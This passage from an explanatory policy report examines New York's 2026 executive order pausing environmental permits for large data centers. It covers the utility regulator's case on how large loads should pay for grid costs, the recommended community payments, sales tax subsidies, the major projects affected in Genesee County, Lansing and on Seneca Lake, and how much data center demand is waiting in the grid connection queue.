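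The last risk is a stranded asset, meaning equipment built for a customer who leaves early or never arrives. The PSC warned that some requests for grid connections are speculative or duplicate each other. A developer who wants one data center may ask for power at several sites, and a utility can't easily tell which request is serious. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) looks at how regulators elsewhere deal with the cost of infrastructure for large projects that "ultimately do not materialize."

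### An invented example of a cancelled project

Suppose a developer asks a utility to connect a 200 MW data center, and the new equipment will cost $100 million. The developer puts down 10 percent, roughly the share that National Grid asks for before design work. The utility has spent $70 million when the developer loses its main tenant and cancels.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| The utility's spending so far | $70 million |
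| Minus the developer's deposit | $10 million |
| Minus equipment the utility can use elsewhere | $15 million |
| Stranded cost | $45 million |

The developer may still owe the $45 million under its contract. But developers often set up a separate company for each project, and that company may own little besides the site. If it can't pay, the PSC has to decide whether the utility's shareholders or its other customers bear the loss.

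If the PSC let the utility recover the full amount from customers over 30 years with a 7 percent return, customers would pay about $3.6 million a year. Split equally among 600,000 customers, the charge would be about $6 a year each, or $181 over the whole period. One cancellation would therefore add only about 50 cents to a monthly bill, but five in the same utility's territory would cost each customer about $30 a year.

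The result depends heavily on the contract. If the utility collected payment as it spent the money, it would have no stranded costs. However, the example leaves out any regional lines or power plants that other companies built because they expected the 200 MW of demand. A deposit with the local utility would not cover those.

### The PSC's case on large loads

The PSC opened Case 26-E-0045 on February 12, 2026, five months before Hochul's order. It carries out Energize NY Development, a plan to change how large customers connect to the grid, which Hochul had announced in January. The case has six aims:

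- modernize the connection process for all buildings
- make grid upgrades more transparent and predictable
- make data centers and similar facilities bear the costs they impose on the electric system
- keep the system reliable
- take the state's climate law into account
- find ways for large loads to push rates down for everyone

These aims can conflict. A factory owner wants a quick, cheap connection, while strict deposits and long contracts protect other customers but make connecting slower and more expensive. The PSC addresses this by sorting large loads into categories, with data centers separate from manufacturers. Its reason is that data centers often bring fewer jobs and less economic development than other industries.

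The PSC may consider requiring data centers to supply their own generation or storage, cut their use when the grid is under strain, sign long-term contracts, or pay extra charges. These measures address different risks. In the example above, a contract with a minimum payment could have covered the cost of the stranded substation, provided that a guarantor with enough money had backed it. A requirement to supply power would not have covered that cost, but it would have helped with scarce supply if the project had gone ahead.

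Hochul has described the case in stronger terms than the PSC. According to her July press release, which WebWire reproduced, data centers will have to bring their own power or accept higher prices. The PSC's order commits it only to considering such requirements.

The case has moved forward since July but has not set any charges. DPS held a technical conference on October 28, meeting a requirement to hold at least one by December 31, 2026. The draft scope for the environmental review covers possible changes to connection procedures and to the rules for dividing costs. *Utility costs and data centers put energy policy at center* (2026) points out that opening the review did not set a final rate structure or guarantee lower bills.

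DPS staff are next due to issue a paper with recommendations by February 12, 2027, though the PSC's secretary can extend the deadline. The public can then comment before the commissioners decide. SEQRA generally prevents an agency from adopting rules until it has finished studying their environmental effects, so new charges will probably take effect some time after the review ends and DEC starts issuing permits again. A developer who signs a connection agreement in between could get the old terms, unless the agreement allows later changes or the PSC applies its new rules to existing customers.

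### What the order requires and what it only suggests

Hochul's order added several tasks to the PSC's case. Some are duties with set dates, but the measures that would cost developers the most are only proposals that agencies must consider or may adopt.

| Step | Who | Is it required? | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical conference | DPS | Yes, by the PSC's February order | December 31, 2026 | Held October 28 |
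| Data Center Interconnection Working Group | DPS | Yes | September 12, 2026 | Unclear |
| Review of utilities' methods, with a report to the PSC | DPS | Yes | October 12, 2026, if the 90 days run from the order | Unclear |
| Community Investment Framework | ESD | Yes, but localities need not use it | September 12, 2026 | Published September 15 |
| Staff paper on large loads | DPS | Yes, by the PSC's February order | February 12, 2027 | Apparently not yet published |
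| New York Grid Acceleration Fund | DPS | No, DPS must only consider it | None | No design announced |
| Dedicated clean power or batteries paid for by data centers | DPS | No, DPS may evaluate it | None | No proposal announced |
| New service terms for data centers | PSC | No | None | Not adopted |

The bill would leave less to the agencies' discretion because it requires a separate rate class for large data centers.

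#### The Grid Acceleration Fund

DPS must consider some way to protect customers from large costs and stranded assets, and the fund is the order's main suggestion. According to ISOC LIVE's summary, the fund could require data centers to:

- pay capital up front for grid improvements
- take part in demand response
- support the purchase of new clean energy
- contribute to an insurance pool

Upfront capital would make the biggest difference in the invented example. If the developer had paid $50 million at the start instead of $10 million, the stranded cost would have been $5 million instead of $45 million. Demand response and clean energy would help if the data center were built, by reducing the need for new lines and adding to supply.

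An insurance pool would cover what a failed developer could not pay. In theory it could be cheap, since a contribution of $4,000 per megawatt from the nearly 12,000 MW of requests in the NYISO queue would raise about $48 million, enough for one cancellation like the one above. But many of those requests are probably speculative, and their developers might withdraw before paying, leaving serious developers to pay for the others' failures. DPS could reduce this problem by charging more for projects without a tenant or secure financing.

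The order doesn't say how much developers would contribute or how DPS should divide the cost among them. It also lets DPS consider using the fund to make energy more affordable, in which case the fund would go beyond insurance and data centers would help pay for more than the costs they cause. The PSC regulates utilities rather than data centers, so the most practical way to collect the money would probably be through the terms on which utilities provide service.

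#### The working group and the utility review

The working group is supposed to resolve problems with connecting data centers and other large loads. Part of its job is to support "beneficiary pays" for the costs of network upgrades and resource adequacy, which means having enough power plants to meet demand. Resource adequacy could become much more expensive for developers than network upgrades. Its cost is also harder to calculate, because a rise in wholesale prices can have many causes, while a substation has a price and usually an identifiable customer.

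DPS must also bring together the utilities that own the state's transmission lines and examine whether their methods for studying large loads are good enough to estimate and manage costs, including the cost of supply. The accuracy of developers' charges depends on these studies. In the example, a 20 percent error in the utility's estimate would amount to $20 million.

Lawyers and others disagree about the order's 90-day deadline for a report. Davis Polk counts from the date of the order, which makes the report due October 12, and expects it to come from the working group. ISOC LIVE's summary instead links the report to the utility review. Hodgson Russ's first alert on the order said the report is due 90 days "thereafter". If the 90 days began when the working group was due, the deadline would be December 11. DPS does not appear to have publicized the group's members or the report.

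### The Community Investment Framework

Money for the grid does little to address a town's concerns about noise, water or traffic, so the order told Empire State Development (ESD) to write a guide for localities that negotiate with developers. ESD released an outline on the day of the order and took comments until August 13. The deadline for the final version fell on a Saturday, and ESD published it the following Tuesday, September 15.

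The framework recommends that developers invest at least $1 million in the host community for each megawatt of utility demand. That would be at least $50 million for a 50 MW data center and $200 million for a 200 MW one. ESD President Hope Knight defended the idea by saying that data centers "are not major local job generators" (Ward, 2026, *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*).

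BKReader's *New York Unveils Data Center Investment Framework* lists a wide range of local uses for the money: roads, water and sewer systems, transit, parks, housing, job training, schools, child care, broadband, public safety and help for small businesses. The framework encourages developers to limit noise, light and water use. The July outline also included labor commitments, such as prevailing wages and local hiring, and public reporting on each project's effects.

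#### What changed between July and September

The changes in the final version seem modest. In July, Hodgson Russ described the figure as a recommended contribution of $1 million per megawatt. News accounts now describe it as "at least" that much, which sounds more like a minimum, though towns can still accept less.

The final framework also encourages localities to require more money if a data center expands or puts greater demands on infrastructure. Otherwise, a town that negotiated over a 60 MW building in a phased project might get nothing extra when the site grew to 200 MW. The framework also advises towns to plan for maintenance costs and for the possibility that the owner abandons the site, according to *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million* (Morales, 2026). For example, a developer might pay for a new water plant that the town would then have to run for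 decades.

ESD did not take all the advice it received. Reinvent Albany, a government watchdog group, wanted it to drop schools and child care, but both remain on BKReader's list. The Building Decarbonization Coalition and 46 other organizations asked ESD in a letter, *Data Center Community Investment Fund Framework* (2026), to name heat pumps, home batteries, rooftop solar and similar upgrades as eligible uses. BKReader does not mention these upgrades, but a town could still try to negotiate for them.

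#### How much is $1 million per megawatt?

Hodgson Russ, which advises on data center projects, called the sums in the July outline "significantly higher than typically seen in host community agreements". Two agreements in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, support this. QTS agreed to pay the city up to $18 million over 18 to 20 years, according to the *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers* from New Jersey's economic development agency (NJEDA). New York's framework would suggest that much for a center of just 18 MW. Google agreed to pay Cedar Rapids about $350,000 to $400,000 a year per building for 15 to 20 years, or at most $8 million per building. Both companies also received 20-year exemptions from about 70 percent of their property taxes.

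The headline figure could shrink in negotiations, because localities can bargain over how and when developers invest. If a developer paid $200 million at $10 million a year for 20 years, the payments would be worth about $106 million today at a 7 percent discount rate.

The formula also counts only demand on the utility, so the recommended payment, unlike the order's 50 MW threshold, would depend on whether a developer generated electricity on site. A 200 MW data center with 150 MW of its own gas turbines might owe only $50 million. Counting only utility demand makes some sense for protecting the grid but much less for compensating neighbors, who would live beside a power plant as well as a data center.

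According to Morales' article, New York towns could receive more than $9 billion in total. That would require more than 9,000 MW of new data centers, with every developer paying the full rate. New York is very unlikely to see that much construction soon.

Nobody has to follow the framework. A town can ask for more or less, and a developer can refuse to pay anything, though the town may then be less willing to approve the project. Federal constitutional law limits what a government can demand in return for a land use permit. The demand must be connected to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. If a developer later argues that a payment wasn't really voluntary, the town can easily defend one toward a sewer plant that the data center will use, but would have a harder time defending one for a playground across town.

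### Do the payments buy consent?

Reinvent Albany's *Recommendations for ESD's Community Investment Framework for Governor's Data Center Moratorium* (2026) warns that many such agreements do little to address a project's actual effects. The group sees them as pay-offs to win over influential locals, community groups and residents. It objects partly because companies receive public subsidies, return some of them as local benefits, and win approval from officials who focus more on the immediate payment than on the long-term results.

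The group wants developers to pay for things that directly reduce harm and last for many years, such as grid equipment and wastewater plants. It opposes checks to residents, which don't help people who move in later. Its model is the $105 million that the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs New York City's transit, committed to the Bronx to offset possible harm from congestion pricing. That money expands existing city programs, so the authority did not have to create a new fund for local politicians to distribute.

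The warning is persuasive, especially about small towns. A $200 million offer could be many times a rural town's annual budget, and a board that turned it down would have to explain its decision to taxpayers. The framework could therefore make a data center more likely to be approved without reducing its harm to the wider region.

But limiting the money to mitigation could greatly reduce what a developer pays. A data center on an old industrial site might need only a modest sewer upgrade and some sound walls. If those cost $20 million, the developer would have little reason under Reinvent Albany's rule to pay the other $180 million. Whether that is fair depends on what the payment is for. ESD sees it partly as the community's share of the wealth a data center creates, which justifies spending on schools, while Reinvent Albany sees it as compensation for harm. These views lead to very different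 totals, and the $1 million figure does not appear to come from an estimate of either.

The group also recommends that agreements disclose every subsidy and promised job, report the results each year and let the public recover subsidies when a company breaks its promises. This would help under both views, and residents could then compare what the public gives a developer with what the developer gives back.

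### The sales tax exemption

Those subsidies can be large. STREAM has requested $462.5 million in sales tax exemptions in Genesee County, about as much as a 462 MW data center would pay under the framework's recommendations. At the 8 percent combined state and local rate common upstate, the exemptions would cover about $5.8 billion of purchases. Sales tax exemptions are unusually valuable to data centers because servers are expensive and owners replace them every few years.

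When Hochul signed the order, she said she would pursue legislation to repeal sales tax exemptions for "massive data centers". The order could not do this because changing a tax law takes a vote of the legislature. In *NY subsidies for Rockland County data centers top $320M, report says*, Khalifeh (2026) described a broader promise to end all sales tax abatements for data centers in the next session, which begins in January 2027. Most of New York's existing data centers are small, and they would keep their exemptions if the repeal applied only to data centers of 50 MW or more.

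Lawmakers would also have to address both the exemption in state law and those that industrial development agencies grant project by project. If they repealed only the exemption in state law, a developer could still seek one from an agency. Reinvent Albany wants these agencies to discourage state sales tax breaks for data centers now and to ban them once a repeal passes.

There does not seem to be a published statewide total for the cost of the exemptions. The best local figure comes from a Reinvent Albany report on Rockland County, north of New York City. Khalifeh reported that the county's development agency and NYPA have supported 11 data centers there with at least $321 million since 2013. The recipients include JPMorgan Chase, Bloomberg and DataBank. The centers created 298 full-time equivalent jobs, so the subsidies came to nearly $1.1 million per job.

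That total includes cheap electricity as well as the sales tax exemption, so it doesn't show the cost of the exemption alone. According to the report, the Rockland centers paid $12.88 per megawatt-hour, while the average New York household paid $244. This comparison overstates the subsidy, since large customers normally pay much less per unit than households even without special treatment. But cheap power from NYPA is still a benefit, and repealing the sales tax exemption would not end it. Reinvent Albany suggests reducing a data center's other subsidies by a dollar for every dollar of cheap power it receives.

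## Projects and communities affected by the pause

The state does not appear to have published a list of the projects the order holds up. Inside Climate News reports pending applications for 39 hyperscale centers but does not name them or say what the developers had applied for. The applications were probably for grid connections rather than DEC permits. Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* reports that developers had asked NYISO for nearly 12,000 MW by May 2026, which would average about 300 MW per center if it was all for those 39.

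In May, developers of 51 large-load projects, including factories, wanted to connect to the grid by 2030, but only one project was under construction, according to Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk*. Of the named projects, the order most clearly affects a 500 MW data center in Genesee County. It has affected the others less so far, because either a town had already blocked the project or the developer was not ready to build.

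### Six large projects

The table covers six projects of 50 MW or more that developers had proposed or were building on July 14, 2026. Only the Genesee County project has a widely cited cost, $19.4 billion (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026). Developers rarely announce which DEC permits they need, so most entries in the permit column are inferences from each project's design.

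| Place | Developer or project | Size and reported cost | DEC permits probably needed | Status on July 14 | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP industrial park (Genesee) | Stream Data Centers | 500 MW, $19.4 billion | Air | Seeking approvals | Probably on hold, though the land sale was continuing in July |
| Lansing (Tompkins) | TeraWulf's Lake Hawkeye | About 300 MW | Air, perhaps wetlands and water | In local review, with no full plan submitted | Redesigned; town ban in doubt |
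| East Fishkill (Dutchess) | 1 Gig Data Center | 1,000 MW | Unknown | Out of the NYISO queue and under a town freeze | Town freeze lasts until mid-2029 |
| Lysander (Onondaga) | Ranalli data center | 300 MW | Unknown | Under a six-month town pause | Town pause was due to expire in early November |
| Seneca Lake (Yates) | Vulcan, formerly Greenidge | 107 MW, with 200 MW more requested | Perhaps air | No new DEC application | Unclear whether the order applies |
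| Somerset (Niagara) | TeraWulf's Lake Mariner | 500 MW expected by late 2026 | Depends on further expansion | Operating and expanding | Can keep operating; any new DEC permits may be on hold |

The table leaves out less well-documented proposals in Yaphank, Oneonta, Orangetown and the two Tonawandas. Some of them may also exceed 50 MW.

The state order adds little in East Fishkill, where the town's own freeze will probably outlast the state's by well over a year. If Lysander let its own pause expire, the order matters more there now than it did in July.

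None of the five developers appears to have reduced a project to below 50 MW or sued the state over the order. TeraWulf has, however, taken the Town of Lansing to court.

### The STAMP data center in Genesee County

The Science, Technology and Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP) is an industrial site between Buffalo and Rochester that the county's economic development agency promotes to large employers. Stream plans to use hydropower from Niagara Falls, recycle water and treat wastewater at its data center there, according to Bisnow. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation, whose territory borders the park, has long opposed industrial development there.

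Stream agreed in March 2026 to buy a site in the park from Plug Power, a hydrogen company based near Albany. The price was between $132.5 million and $142 million, depending on when the sale closed and whether certain equipment was removed, according to H2Tech's *Plug Power executes $132.5 MM definitive agreement with Stream Data Centers* (2026). The deal included land, infrastructure and some substation equipment. The companies set a final deadline of June 30.

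On July 13, the day before the order, Plug announced new terms that fixed the price at $142 million and let Stream buy the land soon, without waiting for the rest of the deal. The companies extended the deadline for the rest to March 31, 2027, to allow time for New York's environmental and regulatory reviews, according to Plug's announcement, which Hydrogen Central republished. The project was therefore already running late before the order.

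Plug's chief executive, Jose Luis Crespo, released a video the same day opposing a moratorium. WSHU's *Plug Power sells land to Stream Data Centers* (2026) quotes him as wanting to protect the grid and taxpayers "without slowing projects already underway". Hochul had not yet signed the order, so he was presumably responding to the bill or to advance word of her plans. Plug also had a financial interest in the sale, as it had lost nearly $1.7 billion the year before and expected more than $80 million in near-term cash from its dealings with Stream.

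After the order, the county agency said only that its lawyers were reviewing the wording, according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). Stream did not respond to reporters. When Axios asked about the project, a member of Hochul's staff said the order would affect projects that "still need" discretionary DEC permits. The order stops the project if DEC had not found any of its applications complete by July 13, but neither Stream nor the state seems to have made public whether it had. A 500 MW center would need about 200 backup generators of 2.5 MW each, so it is hard to see how Stream could do without an individual air permit.

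Stream had paid or deposited $21.5 million by July, about 15 percent of the price, which suggests it intended to wait out the pause rather than abandon the deal. But the March 2027 deadline will probably pass before the state finishes its review. If closing the rest of the deal requires a DEC permit, the companies will have to extend the deadline again or drop the permit condition.

#### What the county and the state could gain or lose

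Stream has asked for $471.5 million in sales and mortgage tax exemptions. Under the state's new guidance for host communities, the suggested payment for a center that drew all 500 MW from the utility would be at least $500 million. The two amounts are close, but the sales tax exemption would cost the state and the county, while the payment would go mainly to the host community.

The tax request looks small beside the project's $19.4 billion cost. At an 8 percent rate, the $462.5 million in sales tax relief would cover about $5.8 billion of purchases, less than a third of that cost. The request may date from a smaller version of the project, or Stream may expect its customers to buy many of the servers and claim the separate exemption in state law. Either way, the public could give up more than $471.5 million. Hochul's promised repeal of the sales tax exemptions could therefore cost Stream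 and its customers more than a one-year delay would.

### TeraWulf's data center in Lansing

TeraWulf first proposed its Lansing data center on about 180 acres of the old coal plant site, according to E&E News' *Finger Lakes data center proposal sparks political uproar*. Reported sizes have ranged from 138 MW to 400 MW, all well above the order's threshold. TeraWulf now plans a data center of up to about 300 MW.

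#### Before the order

Many objections concerned Cayuga Lake. Xanthe Matychak of Trumansburg, across the lake from Lansing, wrote to Lansing officials asking them to protect the lake from "thermal pollution", meaning warm discharge water (Town of Lansing, *Comments received 11.01.2025 11.04.2025*, 2025). The online petition against the project objected to plans to spray up to 700,000 gallons of lake water a day for cooling in very hot weather, and to a power line through wetlands.

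In January 2026, Tompkins County legislators voted almost unanimously to ask DEC to reject the renewal of a water permit tied to the site, according to *Tompkins County urges state to block TeraWulf permit* (2026). They wanted a full environmental review and a new permit process instead. The difference between a renewal and a new permit has mattered more since July, because the order clearly pauses applications for new discretionary permits but may not pause renewals.

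Supporters talked mostly about jobs. One of them, named Brewer, expected Cornell University to cut jobs in the coming years. He told Tompkins Weekly that construction of the project would employ at least 100 electricians and 300 people in all at one time, but he gave no number for the permanent jobs he expected afterward (*Lansing debates year-long construction moratorium amid controversy over proposed AI data center*). He did not expect wastewater to reach the lake.

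During the 2025 dispute over Lansing's proposed moratorium, TeraWulf's lawyers called for Supervisor Ruth Groff and Deputy Supervisor Joseph Wetmore to resign, according to Tompkins Weekly's *TeraWulf attorneys call for resignation of Lansing officials, withdrawal of moratorium*.

#### Does the order stop the project?

TeraWulf's chief strategy officer, Kerri Langlais, told Rochester Beacon that the order "does not change our expectations" for a development that would take several years. Allison DeSario of the campaign No Data Center FLX was confident that the order would affect the project, because TeraWulf had no permits and had not submitted a full plan to the planning board. In a November release on readMedia, opponents called the order's effect on the project unclear.

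Langlais and DeSario could both be right. The order covers a project of this size if it needs a discretionary DEC permit, but TeraWulf does not plan to submit its updated plans and technical studies to the town until February 2027. The town would still have to complete an environmental review, and DEC usually can't find an application complete until that review has reached a certain stage. If the state's pause ends in the second half of 2027, it may not delay the project much.

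In November, TeraWulf also submitted a new design that replaces four buildings with one of about 332,000 square feet, which the company says reduces the building area by 42 percent. The project would still use about the same amount of electricity, so the redesign does not bring it closer to the 50 MW threshold.

*Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* reports that the new cooling system would use air to cool a closed loop of fluid, without taking lake water for routine cooling or discharging any. If TeraWulf builds it that way, it might not need a new water withdrawal permit or a discharge permit for cooling water, two of the approvals the order pauses. An air permit would be harder to avoid, since backing up 300 MW would take about 120 generators of 2.5 MW each. Langlais also said in July that TeraWulf was considering generating power on the site, which would make an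 air permit even more likely.

#### How the order helped bring about a local ban

The order formally applied only to state permits and did not stop Lansing's own review. But it was the immediate reason for the special meeting on September 29 at which most board members leaned toward a ban, according to *Lansing moves toward data center ban as TeraWulf debate reaches turning point*. Officials feared that the town would spend heavily on reviewing the project and then have to redo some of the work because the state had changed its requirements.

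Forty-eight people signed up to speak at a November 17 hearing on Lansing's draft ban, and some of the audience booed TeraWulf's representatives, according to *Lansing could ban data centers tonight after packed public hearing* (2026). The representatives asked the town to keep judging projects individually and to consider possible tax revenue and community benefits. Lisa Martin, a resident, wanted the town to put the lake, the electrical grid and "our peace and quiet" ahead of corporate profit, according to readMedia's *Hundreds of FLX Residents Turn Out for Data Center Ban In Lansing* (2026).

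The town's planning board did not take a side. It told the town board that more information would have been useful in some areas, but that it was confident it could review technically complex projects. Its confidence weakens the argument that a small town can't handle such an application, though the planning board would not have to pay for the consultants.

When the town board voted the next day, Wetmore acknowledged that the project could bring investment, jobs and tax revenue. He voted for the ban because of the project's electricity demand, noise, fuel storage and strain on emergency services, and because he doubted that the town could enforce operating conditions for many years. He also questioned whether negotiated benefits could make up for lasting changes to residents' surroundings. The state's guidance would suggest $300 million in such benefits for a 300 MW center. Laurie Hemmings,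 who also voted yes, cited uncertainty about the AI industry and the effect on neighbors' property values, according to *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban*.

TeraWulf's chief executive, Paul Prager, wrote to residents on October 25 that the company had spent time and money under the existing rules and deserved a decision on the merits. On November 3 its subsidiary filed a petition over Lansing's records, claiming, among other things, that officials improperly communicated through a private email list, according to *TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests*. TeraWulf has separately threatened to sue over the ban.

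TeraWulf held an open house in Lansing on December 1. Resident Harold Mills told a local television station that the contrast between the company's friendly outreach and its legal fight with the town troubled him.

#### Sales tax at TeraWulf's other site

Opponents in Lansing also point to Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's complex in Niagara County. DeSario told Rochester Beacon that the company was greatly expanding the site and had not paid sales tax. TeraWulf reportedly relies on a law from 2000 that exempts property sold to internet data center operators. DeSario said this had surprised the county manager, which suggests that even a host government may not know what revenue it is giving up.

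Gay Nicholson, president of the nonprofit Sustainable Finger Lakes, raised concerns about a fire that broke out at the site in early June. The facility reportedly had no working alarm system or proper fire suppression, and firefighters found unlabeled chemicals. The order does not directly cover the sales tax or the fire, though repealing the sales tax exemption could be expensive for Lake Mariner.

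### The cryptocurrency mine on Seneca Lake

Vulcan, formerly Greenidge, runs more than 20,000 cryptocurrency-mining computers beside its own fossil-fuel power plant on Seneca Lake. The company has 107 MW of capacity and wants another 200 MW from the grid. Ten days after the order, it began trading under its new name and said it planned to develop the site immediately as an AI data center. It had raised nearly $40 million for the effort, Gothamist reported.

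Residents and environmental groups have tried for about six years to close the site. Yvonne Taylor, a co-founder of Seneca Lake Guardian, said that Vulcan "can change its name, but it can't change its track record". Lisa Perfetto, a lawyer at Earthjustice, saw little difference between mining cryptocurrency and running a data center, and said it was up to the governor to clarify the order's scope. Hochul's office referred the question to DEC, which would not say whether the order covered the project. A DEC spokesperson said only that the department had received no new applications about the reported change of use.

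The order puts applications on hold but doesn't forbid an owner to change what its computers do. If Vulcan replaced its mining machines with AI servers inside the existing buildings and its current permits covered the change, DEC might have no application to hold. Vulcan said that its power plant would operate as before and that it would keep to an agreement with the state to cut emissions. Both would help it argue that it needs no new air permit.

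The extra 200 MW would be harder for Vulcan to add. New buildings would count as an expansion, and the finished site could draw about 300 MW. Drawing that power from the grid does not in itself require a DEC permit, but the additional backup generators would probably need one.

Perfetto's argument could also weaken opponents' case. If mining cryptocurrency and running a data center are the same activity, the site is already a data center, and refitting it looks less like building a new one. If they are different, converting the site could count as building a data center, but only if the conversion needs a discretionary permit.

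### Residents who welcomed the pause and workers who opposed it

Local opponents mostly welcomed the order as a first step. DeSario found the news "initially exciting" before she realized that Hochul had not signed the bill. Kenneth Wolkin, president of FLX Strong, called the political implications of choosing an order over the bill "massive, and disappointing". No Kings Collective Albany, which wants the city to regulate data centers, described the order as "a step in the right direction" but "wildly insufficient". One of its leaders, Bryan Paz-Hernandez, told WSHU that Hochul had chosen an order because it would upset fewer people.

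Beyond her objections to the proposed Lansing project, Nicholson argued that an unreliable and expensive electricity system should not take on more demand from new data centers. She said that many of the state's fossil-fuel power plants were old and prone to break down, that storms were putting more strain on the grid, and that electricity delivery rates had risen 110 percent since 2020. She did not attribute the rate increase to data centers.

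Some supporters wanted the state to set common rules. Kate Boicourt, New York director at the Environmental Defense Fund, told Inside Climate News that separate rules in each municipality could simply shift development from one place to another. Dan Panico, Brookhaven's Republican supervisor, had asked state lawmakers to support a regional approach to siting, according to Hughes, while his town prepared its own 18-month moratorium.

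The main opposition from workers came from the building trades. Mark McManus, who leads the national union for plumbers and pipefitters, said a moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs". New York's Building and Construction Trades Council had taken a milder position on the bill in June, supporting more oversight but warning against language that could halt work, according to WinBuzzer's *New York Lawmakers Pass Roadblock For New Data Centers* (2026).

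The jobs argument is strongest at STAMP, where Stream, a developer with a site and millions of dollars committed, may have been ready to hire. But the order only postpones that work unless Stream gives up or moves its investment elsewhere. Stream has another possible site in Texas, where it was due to buy land from Plug for up to $76.5 million at the end of July. That deal was under way before the order, so it is not evidence that the pause drove the company out of New York.

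### Did the order halt $10 billion of development?

CRE Daily's *New York Halts $10B Data Center Pipeline With Yearlong Ban* credits Bisnow for its account of the order. Before Hochul acted, Bisnow's article on the bill said that New York had "$10B of data center projects in the works" for completion by 2030 and warned that the bill could stop much of that investment. Bisnow's article does not list the projects or explain how it reached the total.

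Bisnow used the $10 billion figure for planned investment that a bill with a 20 MW threshold might partly stop. CRE Daily later described the whole amount as stalled by the order, which has a 50 MW threshold. The order spares projects whose permit applications DEC had found complete, but CRE Daily wrote that it spares projects "already near completion".

If it includes computers, $10 billion is far too low a total for planned investment. STAMP alone would cost nearly twice as much. Its reported price works out to $38.8 million per megawatt, and at that rate $10 billion would buy only about 258 MW. Spread over the nearly 12,000 MW of requests in the NYISO queue, it would be about $830,000 per megawatt, too little to pay for the buildings, let alone the servers.

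Bisnow's article names three hyperscale projects, and they offer a possible explanation:

| Project named by Bisnow | Size in the article | Cost at $10.7 million per MW |
|---|---|---|
| STAMP | 500 MW | $5.3 billion |
| Onondaga County, probably the Lysander proposal | 300 MW | $3.2 billion |
| Former Cayuga power plant in Lansing, initial size | 138 MW | $1.5 billion |
| Total | 938 MW | $10 billion |

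A cost of $10.7 million per megawatt is close to common industry estimates for building a data center without its servers. Bisnow may have counted construction costs for roughly these projects, but this is a guess, and many other combinations could produce the same total. Bisnow's article also mentions $10 billion in tax credits for chip factories and a $10 billion research partnership in Albany, but the data center figure includes neither.

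Even if the three projects account for the $10 billion, the order did not halt all of them. Lysander had already paused its project, and TeraWulf was continuing with local review in Lansing. The order probably did put STAMP on hold. STAMP's full $19.4 billion is a better estimate of the investment the order has visibly delayed than the $10 billion in the headline, but none of that money is known to have left New York.

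## Hochul's reasons and the evidence for them

Hochul had a stronger case for new electricity rules than for a pause on environmental permits. New York's grid has little spare capacity, and the state had not decided how data centers should pay for the power and equipment they need. But the permits she paused deal mainly with water, air and wetlands, for which DEC already had rules. So far, data centers account for at most a small part of New Yorkers' high electricity bills, and the order probably overstates the data center demand waiting to connect to the grid.

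### The reasons she gave

According to Hochul's press release, which WebWire reproduced, data centers threaten to "hike up utility bills, deplete our natural resources, and create uncertainty". *New York Gov. Kathy Hochul announces moratorium on data centers* (Leib, 2026) quotes her as saying at the signing that they were "truly threatening to outpace our grid's capacity". WAMC reported that she also mentioned noise.

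According to ISOC LIVE's summary, the order itself also cites air quality, the state's clean energy targets, and the risk that utilities build equipment for customers who never arrive. It adds that the state's existing rules are not ready for the industry. The summary does not include the complaint that data centers bring few permanent jobs, which the New York Public Service Commission made in February when it opened its case on large loads.

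| Reason | Who can do most about it | Does pausing DEC permits help? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | PSC | Only by delaying demand |
| Grid reliability | PSC, utilities and NYISO | Only by delaying demand |
| Speculative projects | PSC and utilities | Hardly |
| Water | DEC and local water suppliers | Yes, if the project needs a DEC water permit |
| Air pollution | DEC | Yes, if the project needs an individual air permit |
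| Noise | Towns | Hardly |
| Few permanent jobs | Legislature and local development agencies | No |
| Rules not ready | PSC, DEC and NYISO | Yes, it gives them time |

### How much demand is waiting?

In the order, Hochul put data center requests in the NYISO queue at nearly 12 GW as of May 2026, with more than 8 GW arriving in 2025. The PSC had published almost the same numbers in February, 11.9 GW and 8.3 GW, but for large loads of every kind, including factories. The governor's staff may have reused the PSC's figures with a later date and attributed them only to data centers.

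By May the whole queue was larger than 12 GW. The New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC), which sets reliability rules for the state's grid, receives a monthly list of the projects. Its July 2026 report shows 53 projects totaling 13,949 MW on May 31, two projects and 1,280 MW more than a month earlier. That implies 51 projects and 12,669 MW at the end of April, which explains why Bisnow and the Regional Plan Association's *Reviewing NYISO's Power Trends Report* both give the same count and 12,670 MW.

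The list names each project, so those that are plainly not data centers can be excluded. Two entries, totaling 1,056 MW, are for Micron's chip factories near Syracuse. Smaller ones are for a state health laboratory, a GE Vernova site and what appears to be a wastewater plant.

Some of the demand isn't in New York. The list places the 400 MW Highwall Data Center in Clearfield County, Pennsylvania, where it would connect to a line that a New York utility owns. A 350 MW project called Patriot Forge would connect to the same line and is probably in Pennsylvania too. Both joined the queue in May, so more than half of that month's growth may have come from projects that DEC has no power to permit or pause.

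A rough count by name gives a better estimate of the data center total. It includes every queue entry whose name suggests computing, plus two very large requests in St. Lawrence County labeled only "Infrastructure". The March 31 queue in NYSRC's May 2026 report has 27 such entries, totaling about 9,000 MW. The same method gives 28 projects and about 9,400 MW in New York on May 31. Adding the two entries for the STAMP industrial park, where Stream plans its data center, raises the total to about 10,300 MW, though other companies in the park may use some of that power.

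The lower published counts fit this range. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* gives 28 large data centers and 9,682 MW. Food & Water Watch counted more than 30, with about 10,000 MW. De Boer's *New York Bans New Data Centers For One Year*, an article on a technology site, gives 24 proposals and 9,000 MW, possibly based on an older list.

| Source of the count | Date | Projects | MW | What it covers |
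|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Public Service Commission | February 2026 | Not given | 11,900 | All large loads |
| NYSRC | March 31, 2026 | 50 | 12,520 | All large loads |
| Bisnow | Probably April 30, 2026 | 51 | 12,670 | All large loads |
| The order | May 2026 | Not given | Nearly 12,000 | Described as data centers |
| NYSRC | May 31, 2026 | 53 | 13,949 | All large loads |
| Food & Water Watch | June 1, 2026 | More than 30 | 10,000 | Hyperscale data centers |
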